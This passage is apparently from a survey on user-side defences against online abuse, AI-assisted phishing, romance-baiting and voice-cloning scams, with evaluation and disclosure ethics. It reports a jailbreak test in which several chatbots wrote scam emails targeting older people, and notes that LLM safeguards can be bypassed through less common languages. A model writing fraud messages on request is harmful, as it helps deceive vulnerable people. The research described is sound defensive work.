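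A developer can use such a model without first supplying examples of bullying, which eases the shortage of training data, but would still need realistic examples to find out how many threats it misses. Hartmann and colleagues compared the tools' design and documentation but did not measure how much abuse each one catches. Emmery's experiments used simple classifiers and small neural networks, so their scores are a poor guide to current LLMs, which can take account of a whole conversation. A developer should still run the same kinds of test on an LLM, using platforms it wasn't adjusted for, threats without swear words and reworded insults.

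The filter also needs access to the messages. It can read email through open standards and web pages through a browser extension, but phones generally stop one app from reading another's conversations. *Take the Power Back* (2026) concerns screen-based personal moderation of hate speech on Instagram. A tool that reads the screen needs less cooperation from the platform, but the phone's owner must trust it with everything displayed there.

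Hiding a message completely can be dangerous, because the recipient may need to know about a threat. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of hate against disabled people, tried three other designs. One used AI to rephrase the comment, one replaced it with a warning about the type of hate, and one showed only a general warning of "ableism". The reader could always click to see the original. For the planner, a warning such as "threat of violence" would be safer than a rephrased message, since a model might soften the threat.

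Keeping the original also limits the damage from false alarms, which will be common wherever abuse is rare. In *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020), only 0.7% of tweets were labelled as cyberbullying by a majority of crowd workers, even though the researchers had filtered the tweets first.

### Dialects and reclaimed words

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective was biased against African-American English, like other toxicity classifiers, and disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. Jigsaw's own early tests found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective also missed a lot of real abuse. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

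LLMs may have inherited some of these errors. Developers including Google and DeepMind used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from training data, which would have removed too much writing by the groups whose text it wrongly flagged. Models trained on the remaining text may handle those groups' writing less well. Researchers then often used Perspective to evaluate the models, so those evaluations could not reveal the problem.

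A gay man who installs a filter with these faults could lose friendly messages from other gay men while still receiving hostile ones that avoid obvious slurs. To separate the two, software needs data on who is speaking to whom and what they said before. Hartmann and colleagues want future classifiers to use such context, but warn that collecting it would put more personal data about vulnerable people in one place. A filter on the recipient's device largely avoids this conflict, because the device already holds the conversation and nobody else needs a copy. The filter can treat a reclaimed slur from an old friend differently from the same word sent by a stranger.

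Mistakes by a recipient's filter also do less harm to the sender than a platform's mistakes. If a platform wrongly removes a post, nobody can read it, whereas a personal filter hides it from one person, who can look at it and correct the filter. But a personal filter's mistakes are hard for anyone else to count. A developer would need to test the filter with speakers of different dialects before releasing it, because users would report only the mistakes they noticed.

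### Help from friends and shared lists

A friend can understand a joke or a veiled threat better than most software. *Against Online Abuse and Toward Sociotechnical Security & Privacy* (Wei, 2025) mentions Squadbox, which lets people recruit friends to help with abusive email, and HeartMob, a community that supports people who have been harassed. But friends who help see private messages and have to read the abuse themselves.

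Software could reduce both problems by passing only the doubtful messages to a friend. Suppose the planner receives 100 messages a day, and her filter classifies 95 with high confidence. The friend would then read five messages instead of 100. The planner could exclude messages from her doctor or union adviser from the friend's review altogether, and ask the friend to tell her at once about any threat.

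People can also share lists of accounts to block. A list needs no language technology and protects a new subscriber immediately, but the people who maintain it can block someone unfairly for every subscriber at once. It also can't recognise an abuser who opens a new account. One content creator in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* described harassers opening new accounts, including one called "I hate wheelchairs". A shared list therefore works well with a filter that reads messages, because the filter can catch familiar kinds of abuse from new accounts.

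### The burden on the person being abused

Even a very good filter leaves the abuser free to continue, and it gives the victim more work. Wei and co-authors collected 219 pieces of advice on avoiding online hate and harassment, reduced them to 45 distinct practices, and asked 24 experts to rank them. Nearly every expert observed that users are currently the ones mainly responsible for their own safety. The experts thought easing this burden would require healthier online communities that make everyone safer.

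Wei and the co-authors deliberately collected advice for individuals, so the 45 practices can't show how much platforms do. They also asked the experts what might shift the burden away from users, which invited answers about that burden. But the experts averaged ten years' experience in this area, and their view fits what others have found about victims' lives. Warford and colleagues report that many at-risk users censored themselves or greatly reduced their use of technology, because it often felt safer to take part less.

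That finding is also a reason to build the filter. The planner already bears a burden if she reads every threat, blocks each new account by hand or leaves the forum. A filter that needs little adjustment could take away some of that burden, but one that needs constant correction will only add to it. The time she spends on the filter is therefore as important a test as its accuracy.

Relying on platforms also leaves victims with work to do, because platforms often wait for users to report abuse. In *A Civics-oriented Approach to Understanding Intersectionally Marginalized Users' Experience with Hate Speech* (2024), users said that the success of reports on Facebook depended on how many people reported, and that reports sometimes failed to get an account removed. The available categories often didn't fit what had happened to them. Hartmann and colleagues add that platforms have cut moderation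 staff and loosened their rules since 2024. Someone receiving threats now can't wait for platforms to improve their moderation.

The objection is much harder to answer when it concerns the abuser. A company could use personal filters as an excuse to cut moderation further, and the planner's colleagues could go on spreading rumours that she never sees. Her filter can help with this only indirectly, by keeping each hidden message with its sender and date. She could then give a friend or her union the evidence for a complaint to the platform, her employer or the police without rereading it all, though she can't control whether anyone acts on the complaint.

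## Protecting people from impersonation and scams

The planner's abuse filter looks for hostile messages, but people trying to deceive someone usually write friendly ones. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which a criminal befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. The researchers tested Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service on romance-baiting conversations, and none of the tools detected any of them.

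Many scams have two victims, the person deceived and the person imitated. Suppose a criminal copies the planner's voice from a video she posted, phones her mother and asks for money for a hospital bill. The mother may lose her savings, and the planner may not hear about the call for days. Only the mother can check the call while it is happening, because nobody contacted the planner.

### Cheap, tailored messages

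A phishing email tempts its reader to click a malicious link, and it works better if it mentions the reader's job or interests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found that researching one person and writing them a tailored email took about 34 minutes by hand, while having their software do both cost about four cents.

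The 101 participants were recruited around universities and thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. Each received one of four kinds of email: an ordinary scam, an email written by human experts, an email that AI wrote after searching the web for information about that person, or an AI email that a human could correct. An earlier experiment with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared emails written by GPT with emails based on an expert method for making a deception credible and relevant.

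*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on about 7,700 people at a university, run as part of the university's security training. The software started with only an email address, searched for public information and wrote the phishing email with open models small enough to run on one graphics card. The table shows how many recipients clicked.

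| Experiment | Generic email | Email by human experts | Email by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 4% | 24% | 10% |

The results of the last two experiments seem to conflict on whether AI has caught up with people, but the comparisons were different. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person. Czybik and colleagues wrote 100 emails individually by hand, and their AI emails came from much weaker models. The earlier result is also imprecise, because with about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 72%.

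In Czybik and colleagues' study, generic emails did about equally well whether a person or an LLM wrote them, so fluent writing alone gave the AI no advantage. The improvement came from tailoring the emails, which LLMs can do cheaply. The handwritten emails took about seven minutes each, or $2.40 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Dividing that by the share of recipients who clicked gives a cost of about $10 per click. The AI emails cost three cents each, or 30 cents per click. A criminal who will take money from anybody would therefore choose the AI, though one who needs a particular person to click might still write by hand.

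More personal detail does not always help the attacker. In Czybik and colleagues' test, people with the most public information clicked less often than others, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their own jobs. With each extra level, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%. At that rate, if 10% said they would click on the least personal email, about 19% would say so for the most personal one. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were simulated, so these figures describe only what people said they would do.

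### The test with older volunteers

In 2025 Reuters journalists worked with two researchers to test whether chatbots would help criminals target older people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes how they first sent 40 requests for scam messages to each of six models. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Each of the others complied with one or more kinds of request at least 70% of the time. Meta's AI wrote an email offering free coffee even though the goal stated in the prompt was to "scam users for money".

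The researchers then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers knew only that they had joined a study about emails. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked a link. According to the Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025), the test used nine different emails from five chatbots, and five of the nine drew clicks.

This experiment shows that emails from ordinary chatbots can deceive older people. It does not show that they deceive more people than human-written scams would, because no volunteers received human-written emails. The experiment is also too small to rank the chatbots. Eight of Meta's 91 emails drew clicks and none of ChatGPT's 33 did, but if ChatGPT's true rate were also 9%, 33 emails would draw no clicks about one time in 20.

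### Long conversations and cloned voices

Romance-baiting takes far more work than an email scam. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, most of them trafficking survivors forced into the work. In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them by text, and senior staff then took the money. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said workers used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish their tone and draft replies. None described software that ran a whole scam. They said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than pay-per-use AI models.

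To see whether an LLM could build trust, Gressel and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners every day for a week. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an LLM. It added typing errors, waited before replying and sometimes restarted the conversation itself. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the LLM asked, 46% of volunteers installed the app, compared with 18% when the human asked.

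The difference is about ten people against four. The human partners were university workers with six hours' training, who may have been less persuasive than experienced scammers. The human and LLM partners also recommended different apps. The experiment is stronger evidence that an LLM can keep up a false identity for a week than that it outperforms professional scammers.

Voice cloning extends the same deception to phone calls. The software uses a recording of someone to produce new speech in a similar voice, and the words can come from a criminal or an LLM. In "distress" scams, callers imitate a relative in trouble. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists over $5 million in reported losses from these scams in 2025. Some of the callers may not have needed voice cloning, because a frightened grandparent can mistake a crying stranger for a grandchild.

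### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $20.9 billion in 2025. It began to publish separate figures for complaints that mention AI, and these complaints accounted for $893 million of the losses.

| Type of complaint | All losses, 2025 | Losses with an AI tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
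| Posing as a firm's boss or supplier | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as a government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

People over 60 reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, about two-fifths of the total.

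The true share is probably higher than 4.3%. IC3 treats "AI Related" as a tag that someone can add after choosing another type of crime, and the FBI warns that many victims do not realise AI was involved. For example, someone deceived by a well-translated love letter has no way to know whether AI translated it. Some errors may instead inflate the share, for instance if a victim mentions AI because the fake investment promised an AI trading program. The FBI's figures for older victims show no such tag for 2023 or 2024, so they can't show a trend.

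Other official figures do not separate AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to impostors in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. In Britain, scams that trick people into making a bank transfer cost £576.4 million in 2025, up 19%, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a further £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% from a year earlier. Losses rose even though Britain's refund rules had taken effect. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, credits the rules with better outcomes for victims but says refunds are not stopping the fraud.

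AI alone is unlikely to explain these increases, since losses in Singapore fell over the same period. *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (Chua, 2026) reports a drop to S$410.6 million from more than S$500 million a year earlier. Criminals who target Singapore can use the same models as those who target Britain, so policing, banking rules and habits must matter too.

All these totals measure money, so they mostly leave out the people whom criminals impersonate. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database between January and June 2026, a record for the first half of a year. The main causes were account takeover and identity fraud. In both, a criminal poses as a real person, often to deceive a company.

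### What each defence needs

The planner's mother could look for signs that a machine wrote a message, signs of a scam in the conversation, or proof of who is contacting her.

| Defence | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting machine-written text | Honest senders who rarely use AI | Scams written by people, and honest messages written with AI |
| Detecting a scam from the conversation | Access to the whole exchange | Scammers who move the victim to another app |
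| Checking identity through a second channel | A phone number or other contact that the recipient already had | Strangers met online, and stolen accounts |

Detecting machine-written text becomes less useful as more honest people write with AI. Suppose the mother receives 1,000 messages from strangers, of which ten are scams, and AI wrote nine of the ten. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag those nine, but if AI also wrote a tenth of the 990 honest messages, it would flag 99 of them too, and only 8% of its warnings would concern scams. If AI wrote half of the honest messages, the figure would fall below 2%. Better detectors can't solve this problem, because this one already makes no mistakes about who wrote what. It would also flag the planner's forum posts, because she uses an LLM to disguise her style.

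Judging emails by their intent works better. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, but only 18 of the emails were legitimate, too few to show that false alarms are rare. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 18 right. Someone who receives 40 legitimate emails a day would see about six false warnings from such a model.

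Heiding and Lermen point out that a malicious message can be identical to a legitimate one, which limits how well any message can be judged on its own. An invitation to apply for a research job, for example, is fraudulent only if there is no job. In Czybik and colleagues' test, the university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 emails. Attackers can also rewrite an email until the models that defenders use no longer flag it.

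A whole conversation contains more evidence of a scam than a single message. In romance-baiting, a stranger's "wrong number" text leads to questions about the target's job and savings, a move to an encrypted app, weeks of affection and finally an investment. Each message may be harmless on its own, but few honest friendships follow that course. A detector has to process the whole conversation, and it can lose access to the first part when the conversation changes apps.

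People can check a caller's identity without having to judge the message. A mother who gets a suspicious call in her daughter's voice can hang up and call her daughter on the number she already has. A criminal who has copied the daughter's voice controls only the call they made, so the mother reaches her real daughter. A video call on the scammer's app would be a much weaker check, because insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study described brief calls with face-swapping software as routine. Calling back also can't expose a romance scammer whom the victim has met only online, because the scammer supplied every contact detail.

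Heiding and Lermen recommend building such checks into email and messaging through digital signatures, which would let software verify that a message came from a certain account or organisation. A signature would stop a stranger from posing as the planner's bank, but not someone who had taken over her account.

### Scam detection on the phone

Google offers a phone feature that detects scams from the conversation during a call. According to *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, if an unknown caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone sounds an alert, vibrates and displays a warning. *Use Scam Detection* says Pixel 9 and later phones run Gemini Nano, a small LLM, while older ones use other on-device models. Google says the phone doesn't store the call's audio or transcript or send them anywhere.

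The feature's availability depends on the phone and the country. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, by February 2026 call detection was available on Pixel phones in 12 countries, including the US, India, Japan and Mexico, and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the US. The Samsung version worked only in English, according to The Tech Outlook. Detection for texts in the Google Messages app was available in more than 20 countries and several languages, including Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Google's more capable model, which the company says is better at recognising romance-baiting, checked texts only on the newest expensive phones in the US, Canada and Britain.

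Google admits that the feature is "not 100% accurate", but does not give a rate for missed scams or false alarms in its announcement. It says Android's defences as a whole protect users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That number includes ordinary spam, and some of the suspected calls and messages may have been harmless. Google also cites an evaluation in which Counterpoint Research found Android's AI protections the most comprehensive on any mobile platform, but this describes how much the protections cover, not how often they are right. Since the model runs on the phone, outside researchers could test it without Google's help by playing it recorded scams and honest calls.

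The announcement also describes an IT professional who received a convincing call from someone who claimed to be from his bank and reported a suspicious charge. The warning prompted him to hang up and check his banking app, which showed no such charge. Detection probably helps most by prompting people to check through a second channel, so a warning can be useful without being certain if it gets someone to pause.

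The feature is weakest when a scammer imitates someone the user knows. Google never applies it to calls with saved contacts, which protects private conversations and avoids many false alarms. If a scammer called the mother from a forged version of her daughter's number, the detector might therefore ignore the call. According to The Stack, the text version examines only messages from people the user doesn't know, so it has the same gap when a criminal takes over a friend's account. It also can't check messages once the victim moves from Google Messages to WhatsApp.

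This research is hard to classify as either industry-centred or user-centred. The user would bear the loss from a scam, the computing happens on the user's phone, and call detection stays off until the user turns it on. These features meet several of Emmery's criteria, including processing text locally and working without expert adjustment. But Google trains the model, chooses which phones receive it and decides what counts as a scam. According to The Stack, Google also reserves the right to process unencrypted text messages briefly to detect spam, so texts are less private than calls.

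The case is best described as mixed, and it shows that a provider can build much of what Emmery wanted when it has a reason to. Google bears little of its users' losses from scams, but it can use scam protection to sell phones. That may also explain why the best version appeared first on expensive phones, which many people at high risk can't afford.

### What the imitated person can do

The planner learns that somebody is using her voice when her mother calls her back, not from any of these detectors. Checking through a second channel therefore helps both victims. Other remedies depend on whether the imitation leaves something she can find.

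Someone impersonated on a false profile can ask the platform to remove it. A phone call leaves nothing to remove, and the impersonated person won't see a private message unless its recipient shows it to them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover calls in which a cloned voice asks for money for a hospital bill.

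Provenance marks show where a recording came from. One kind is a digitally signed record of who made a file and how they edited it, and another is a hidden signal that an AI company's software adds to everything it generates. A signed record can help the planner show that a real video is hers. Neither kind stops a criminal who uses open software that adds no mark, and an ordinary phone call cannot display one. A missing mark would be suspicious only if nearly all legitimate recordings carried marks.

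Laws on likeness give people rights over their name, face or voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for example, recognises a property right in a person's voice. Such laws are useful against an advertiser or software company that can be identified and sued, but much less useful against the gangs behind romance-baiting. Gressel and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than 0.05% of these perpetrators are ever caught.

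The FTC has brought a dozen cases under its 2024 Impersonation Rule, stopped the schemes involved and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. That is about 2% of what Americans reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone. The rule covers people who pose as businesses or government agencies, so it would apply to someone who imitated the planner's bank but not to someone who imitated the planner.

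For now, her most practical protection is an agreement with her mother that whenever one of them asks for money, the other hangs up and calls back. The agreement costs nothing, but it works only with people she has thought to warn.

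## Testing a defence under users' conditions and releasing it

The planner's abuse filter could do well in laboratory tests and still be a nuisance on her phone, because most of the messages she receives are harmless. Suppose she gets 200 messages a day, 1% of them abusive. The filter has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. The table compares her day with a test set of 200 messages, half of them abusive.

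| | Test set | The planner's day |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 100 | 2 |
| Abusive messages caught | 90 | 1.8 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 5 | 9.9 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95% |

The filter is the same in both columns, but on the planner's phone harmless messages outnumber abusive ones by 99 to one. At that ratio, a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.9%.

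Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn that the popular ROC curve can also hide low precision when attacks are rare. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and neither depends on how common attacks are. In their example, with one attack per 100 harmless cases, the curve looks excellent although precision is too low for many security uses.

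A filter's own scores can mislead in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against data that was half toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that data, the odds would be nine to one. In the planner's messages, where there is one toxic message for every 99 others, the same score would mean odds of nine to 99, or a chance of about 8%.

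*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse hate speech detectors do on real posts. Three people labelled each of 240,000 random tweets from one day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hate speech. The detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2% on short tests of known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

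Many of the false alarms were insults that did not target a group, which the planner would probably want to hide anyway. The detectors also date from 2024, and the LLMs among them had only 8 billion parameters. A current model would probably do better, but a developer still needs to test it on messages in which abuse is as rare as it is for users.

### Hiding, delaying or blurring

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does with the message. Suppose that reading an abusive message counts as 10 points of harm to the planner. Filtering a harmless message counts as 5 points if the filter hides it, 1 if it delays it until evening and 0.2 if it blurs it until she taps. These values are invented, and she would have to set her own.

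The next table gives the total points she would lose each day with the filter above and with a stricter setting, which has 60% recall but flags only 0.5% of harmless messages. Without a filter, she would lose 20 points from the two abusive messages.

| Action | 90% recall, 5% false alarms | 60% recall, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 51.5 | 13.0 |
| Delay | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Blur | 4.0 | 8.2 |

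Hiding messages at the looser setting is worse than having no filter, while blurring works best at that setting. More generally, let *q* be the probability that a message is abusive, *M* the cost of reading abuse and *F* the cost of acting on a harmless message. The filter should act when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*, or

*q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

With the planner's costs, the filter should hide a message only if *q* is above 33%, but the threshold is 9% for delaying it and 2% for blurring it. The calculation assumes that she leaves blurred abuse unopened and that a late warning does no harm. The second assumption is wrong for a threat about that evening, so a filter that delays insults should still tell her about threats immediately.

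People also disagree about what they want filtered. A survey in *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026) found that users could differ significantly on how severe the same tweet was and whether it was acceptable. A single filtering threshold will therefore suit some users badly.

### What field trials have found

Most of the field evidence concerns social-media feeds. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the first, the platform hid a comment only after someone had reported it and a model predicted that moderators would remove it. This reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%, probably because many people had read them before anyone reported them. Testing the model alone would not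 have revealed this delay.

In the second trial, Nextdoor scored posts and comments with Perspective as soon as people wrote them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. In both trials, the filter had no effect on how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive content they wrote.

However, only about one in 1,700 posts the second trial's control group saw was offensive, so most participants had little to gain from the filter. Grüning and Katsaros did not measure well-being, and their result is weak evidence about targets of deliberate harassment. Users in the first trial could choose to see all comments but did so less than 1% of the times the option appeared, so a developer can't count on users to correct a bad default.

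Researchers can use a browser extension to test a filter without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to such trials, in which the extension intercepts and changes a feed before the user sees it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people and randomly assigned some to a filter for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The filter used Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective, and hid 7% of the content.

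Over six weeks, people with the filter spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there. Their own posts and comments also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Nextdoor's filter had no such effect, possibly because it used a much higher threshold and hid far less. The fall in ad views gives a platform a financial reason not to offer a strong filter, even if users would benefit.

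A later trial found that a filter can harm its users. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Among the 664 people analysed, the filter raised anxiety symptoms by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression symptoms by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of content at random had no such effect.

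People with the filter also became lonelier, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from personal contacts. The researchers suggest that people learn what others around them are talking about even from hostile posts. They recommend that platforms consider labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, though they did not test this.

The participants had not asked for a filter and mostly did not notice it, and the extension did not filter direct messages. The planner would choose her filter and know what it was doing, so it might affect her differently. But the result is a good reason to blur content rather than hide it, and to measure users' well-being as well as the filter's accuracy.

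Trials also need to count the people who stop using a defence. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Chhabra, De, Duskin and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that rearranged social-media feeds. Of the 17,095 people who installed it between July and September 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it the following January. An abuse filter with 90% recall that lost users at the same rate would, by January, catch about 28% of the abuse sent to everyone who had installed it.

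### Informed attackers, ordinary phones and later months

An attacker may have a copy of the defence. To test the filter against such an attacker, a developer can give the software to testers and ask them to reword threats until the filter misses them, while other readers check that the messages are still threatening. To test the style tool, the developer should take the attacker's role and retrain a classifier on rewritten texts, as Khan and colleagues did.

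The number of attempts also matters. If the filter misses each new wording 10% of the time, independently of the others, an abuser who sends ten versions has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. An abuser who can practise on a copy of the filter will do better, so the developer should report how many attempts the testers needed to get past it.

Tests on a server may not show how a tool performs on a phone. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on LLMs and security and found at least one of nine methodological pitfalls in every paper. These pitfalls include drawing conclusions about one model from tests on another and failing to identify the exact model version. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

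Evertz and colleagues found in experiments that a model's version and degree of compression affected its precision, recall and resistance to attempts to make it break its rules. A developer should therefore test the exact compressed file that users will download, on the oldest phone the tool supports. The test users should have no technical training and should install the tool from its public instructions without help.

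Testing also has to continue after release, because both the software and the abuse will change. Arp and colleagues warn that mixing old and new examples in training and test data makes a detector look better than it is. A developer should train on messages up to a certain date and test on later ones.

Keeping a fixed set of old messages is also useful. If the filter's results on that set change, the software has changed. For example, Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it, which changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. If the filter's results fall only on new messages, abusers have probably changed their language.

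### Trials with people at risk

The most informative trials would involve people who are being harassed or watched, but those people would also suffer most if a trial went wrong. *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (Chua, Parkin and colleagues) gives the example of someone whose partner tracks them through their phone. If they follow advice to throw the phone away, they may lose access to housing and financial help, evidence for a court case, and a way to keep track of the abuser. They may also have little time alone to follow any advice. The paper recommends looking for such harms in advance, including burdens on users, misuse, misclassification and ways a measure could make the original problem worse.

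A trial of the filter could start with invented messages and continue with volunteers' old ones, processed on their own devices so that researchers receive only counts. The filter could then run silently for a few weeks, recording what it would flag. It should start blurring messages only after that. Participants would need somebody to contact and a way to switch the filter off at once, and they should agree with the researchers beforehand on when to stop the trial.

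Testing the style tool requires more caution, because a writer it fails to protect can't become anonymous again. Before the planner uses it, testers should write invented complaints, and researchers acting as the employer should try to identify who wrote them.

Missed abuse is hard to measure in a field trial. The filter in the first example leaves about 188 messages a day unflagged, of which only 0.2 are abusive, so a researcher checking a random sample would have to read roughly 940 private messages to find one miss. Letting participants report abuse that gets through is less intrusive. Small samples are also a problem. A filter with only 90% recall for threats would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time, so a perfect result on 30 threats is weak evidence that the filter is safe.

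Publishing the results can expose participants too. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), a study of researchers who had experienced online harassment, reports demographics only for the whole group and alters or cuts some quotations to hide identifying details. People who run such studies may also need support, since researchers who study threats to individuals told Usman and colleagues that the work was emotionally straining.

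### Ethics and disclosure in NLP security papers

Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 papers to examine how far NLP security researchers follow the ethical norms of cybersecurity. They searched the ACL Anthology by keyword and selected relevant papers by title and, where necessary, abstract. This gave them 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They excluded preprints so that every paper had passed peer review. To check their coverage, they followed citations from 11 well-known NLP papers and estimated that their sample included at least 35% of the security papers at the main ACL venues.

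Of the 80 papers reviewed, 41 did not discuss ethics and none reported coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers tell whoever can fix a flaw before they publish it. About 36% of the papers had no usable code, because the researchers had released none, the link was broken or the repository was empty. English appeared in 97% of the papers, and only one paper dealt with a truly low-resource language, Tibetan.

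Researchers may have warned companies without mentioning it in their papers. Many of the papers also attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or older open models such as BERT. But readers can't tell whether anyone received a warning unless the paper says so, which would take only one sentence.

The focus on English matters for defences as well as attacks. Lent and colleagues cite evidence that multilingual models can be easier to attack and that people can bypass LLMs' safeguards by using less common languages. In *HateDay*, the best detectors' average precision was 23.1% for five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. A filter that works in English may therefore fail when a user's relatives or harassers write to her in another language.

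Coordinated disclosure works best when one company controls the system and can change it. The researchers who recovered a layer of OpenAI's production models told OpenAI first and published after the company had reduced the risk. Lent and colleagues recommend giving affected parties 60 to 90 days' notice, citing a finding that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure.

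Sometimes nobody can supply a patch, because a flaw may affect a whole class of models or a company may be able to remove it only through expensive retraining. After researchers found child sexual abuse material in the image dataset LAION-5B, its makers took it offline, but developers still had to decide what to do about models they had already trained on it. An open model may have no active maintainer, and thousands of people may have copies. Researchers who test dozens of models also find it hard to contact every affected developer.

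Disclosing a finding to a vendor may not help when the harmed party is the public. Suppose a researcher discovers that punctuation reveals writers' ages. The makers of profiling software have no flaw to fix, and telling them first would only help them improve their product. Everyone who posts is at risk, and no patch can protect what they have already written. The researcher could still use the months before publication to add a defence to the style tool and brief organisations that help whistleblowers or abuse victims.

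When researchers can't coordinate with a vendor, Lent and colleagues recommend that they do their best to warn model providers and hosting platforms, then consider disclosure to other affected parties. If attackers are likely to exploit the finding, an emergency response team or another trusted group may be a suitable recipient. Researchers should then decide whether to publish, and explain that decision in the paper.

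They also recommend planning from the start of a project to minimise harm, and including less common languages with the consent of the communities that speak them. Researchers should release demonstration code where appropriate, and explain why if they don't.

### Tools that abusers can use too

The planner's colleagues could use her style tool to send threats that she can't match to their other writing. They could also study a published attack on abuse filters to get insults past hers. This is called dual use, where the same work can serve legitimate and harmful purposes. None of the papers in Lent and colleagues' survey discussed dual use, although 37% mentioned misuse.

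Releasing a tool openly lets outsiders check whether it keeps drafts private, repair it and adapt it to other languages. Secrecy also tends to favour attackers with time to spare. Lent and colleagues argue that criminals will reimplement a published attack even if its code is withheld, while busy defenders may not be able to test their systems without the code. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* similarly argues for publishing research on harassment because it does more to help address the problem than to guide harassers.

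In a staged release, a developer would first give a tool to organisations that support people at risk. These organisations could find dangerous failures while the tool had few users, and the developer could fix them before releasing it more widely. But this leaves out people without access to such an organisation, and somebody may leak the software. If the tool runs privately on users' devices, the developer also can't see who is misusing it.

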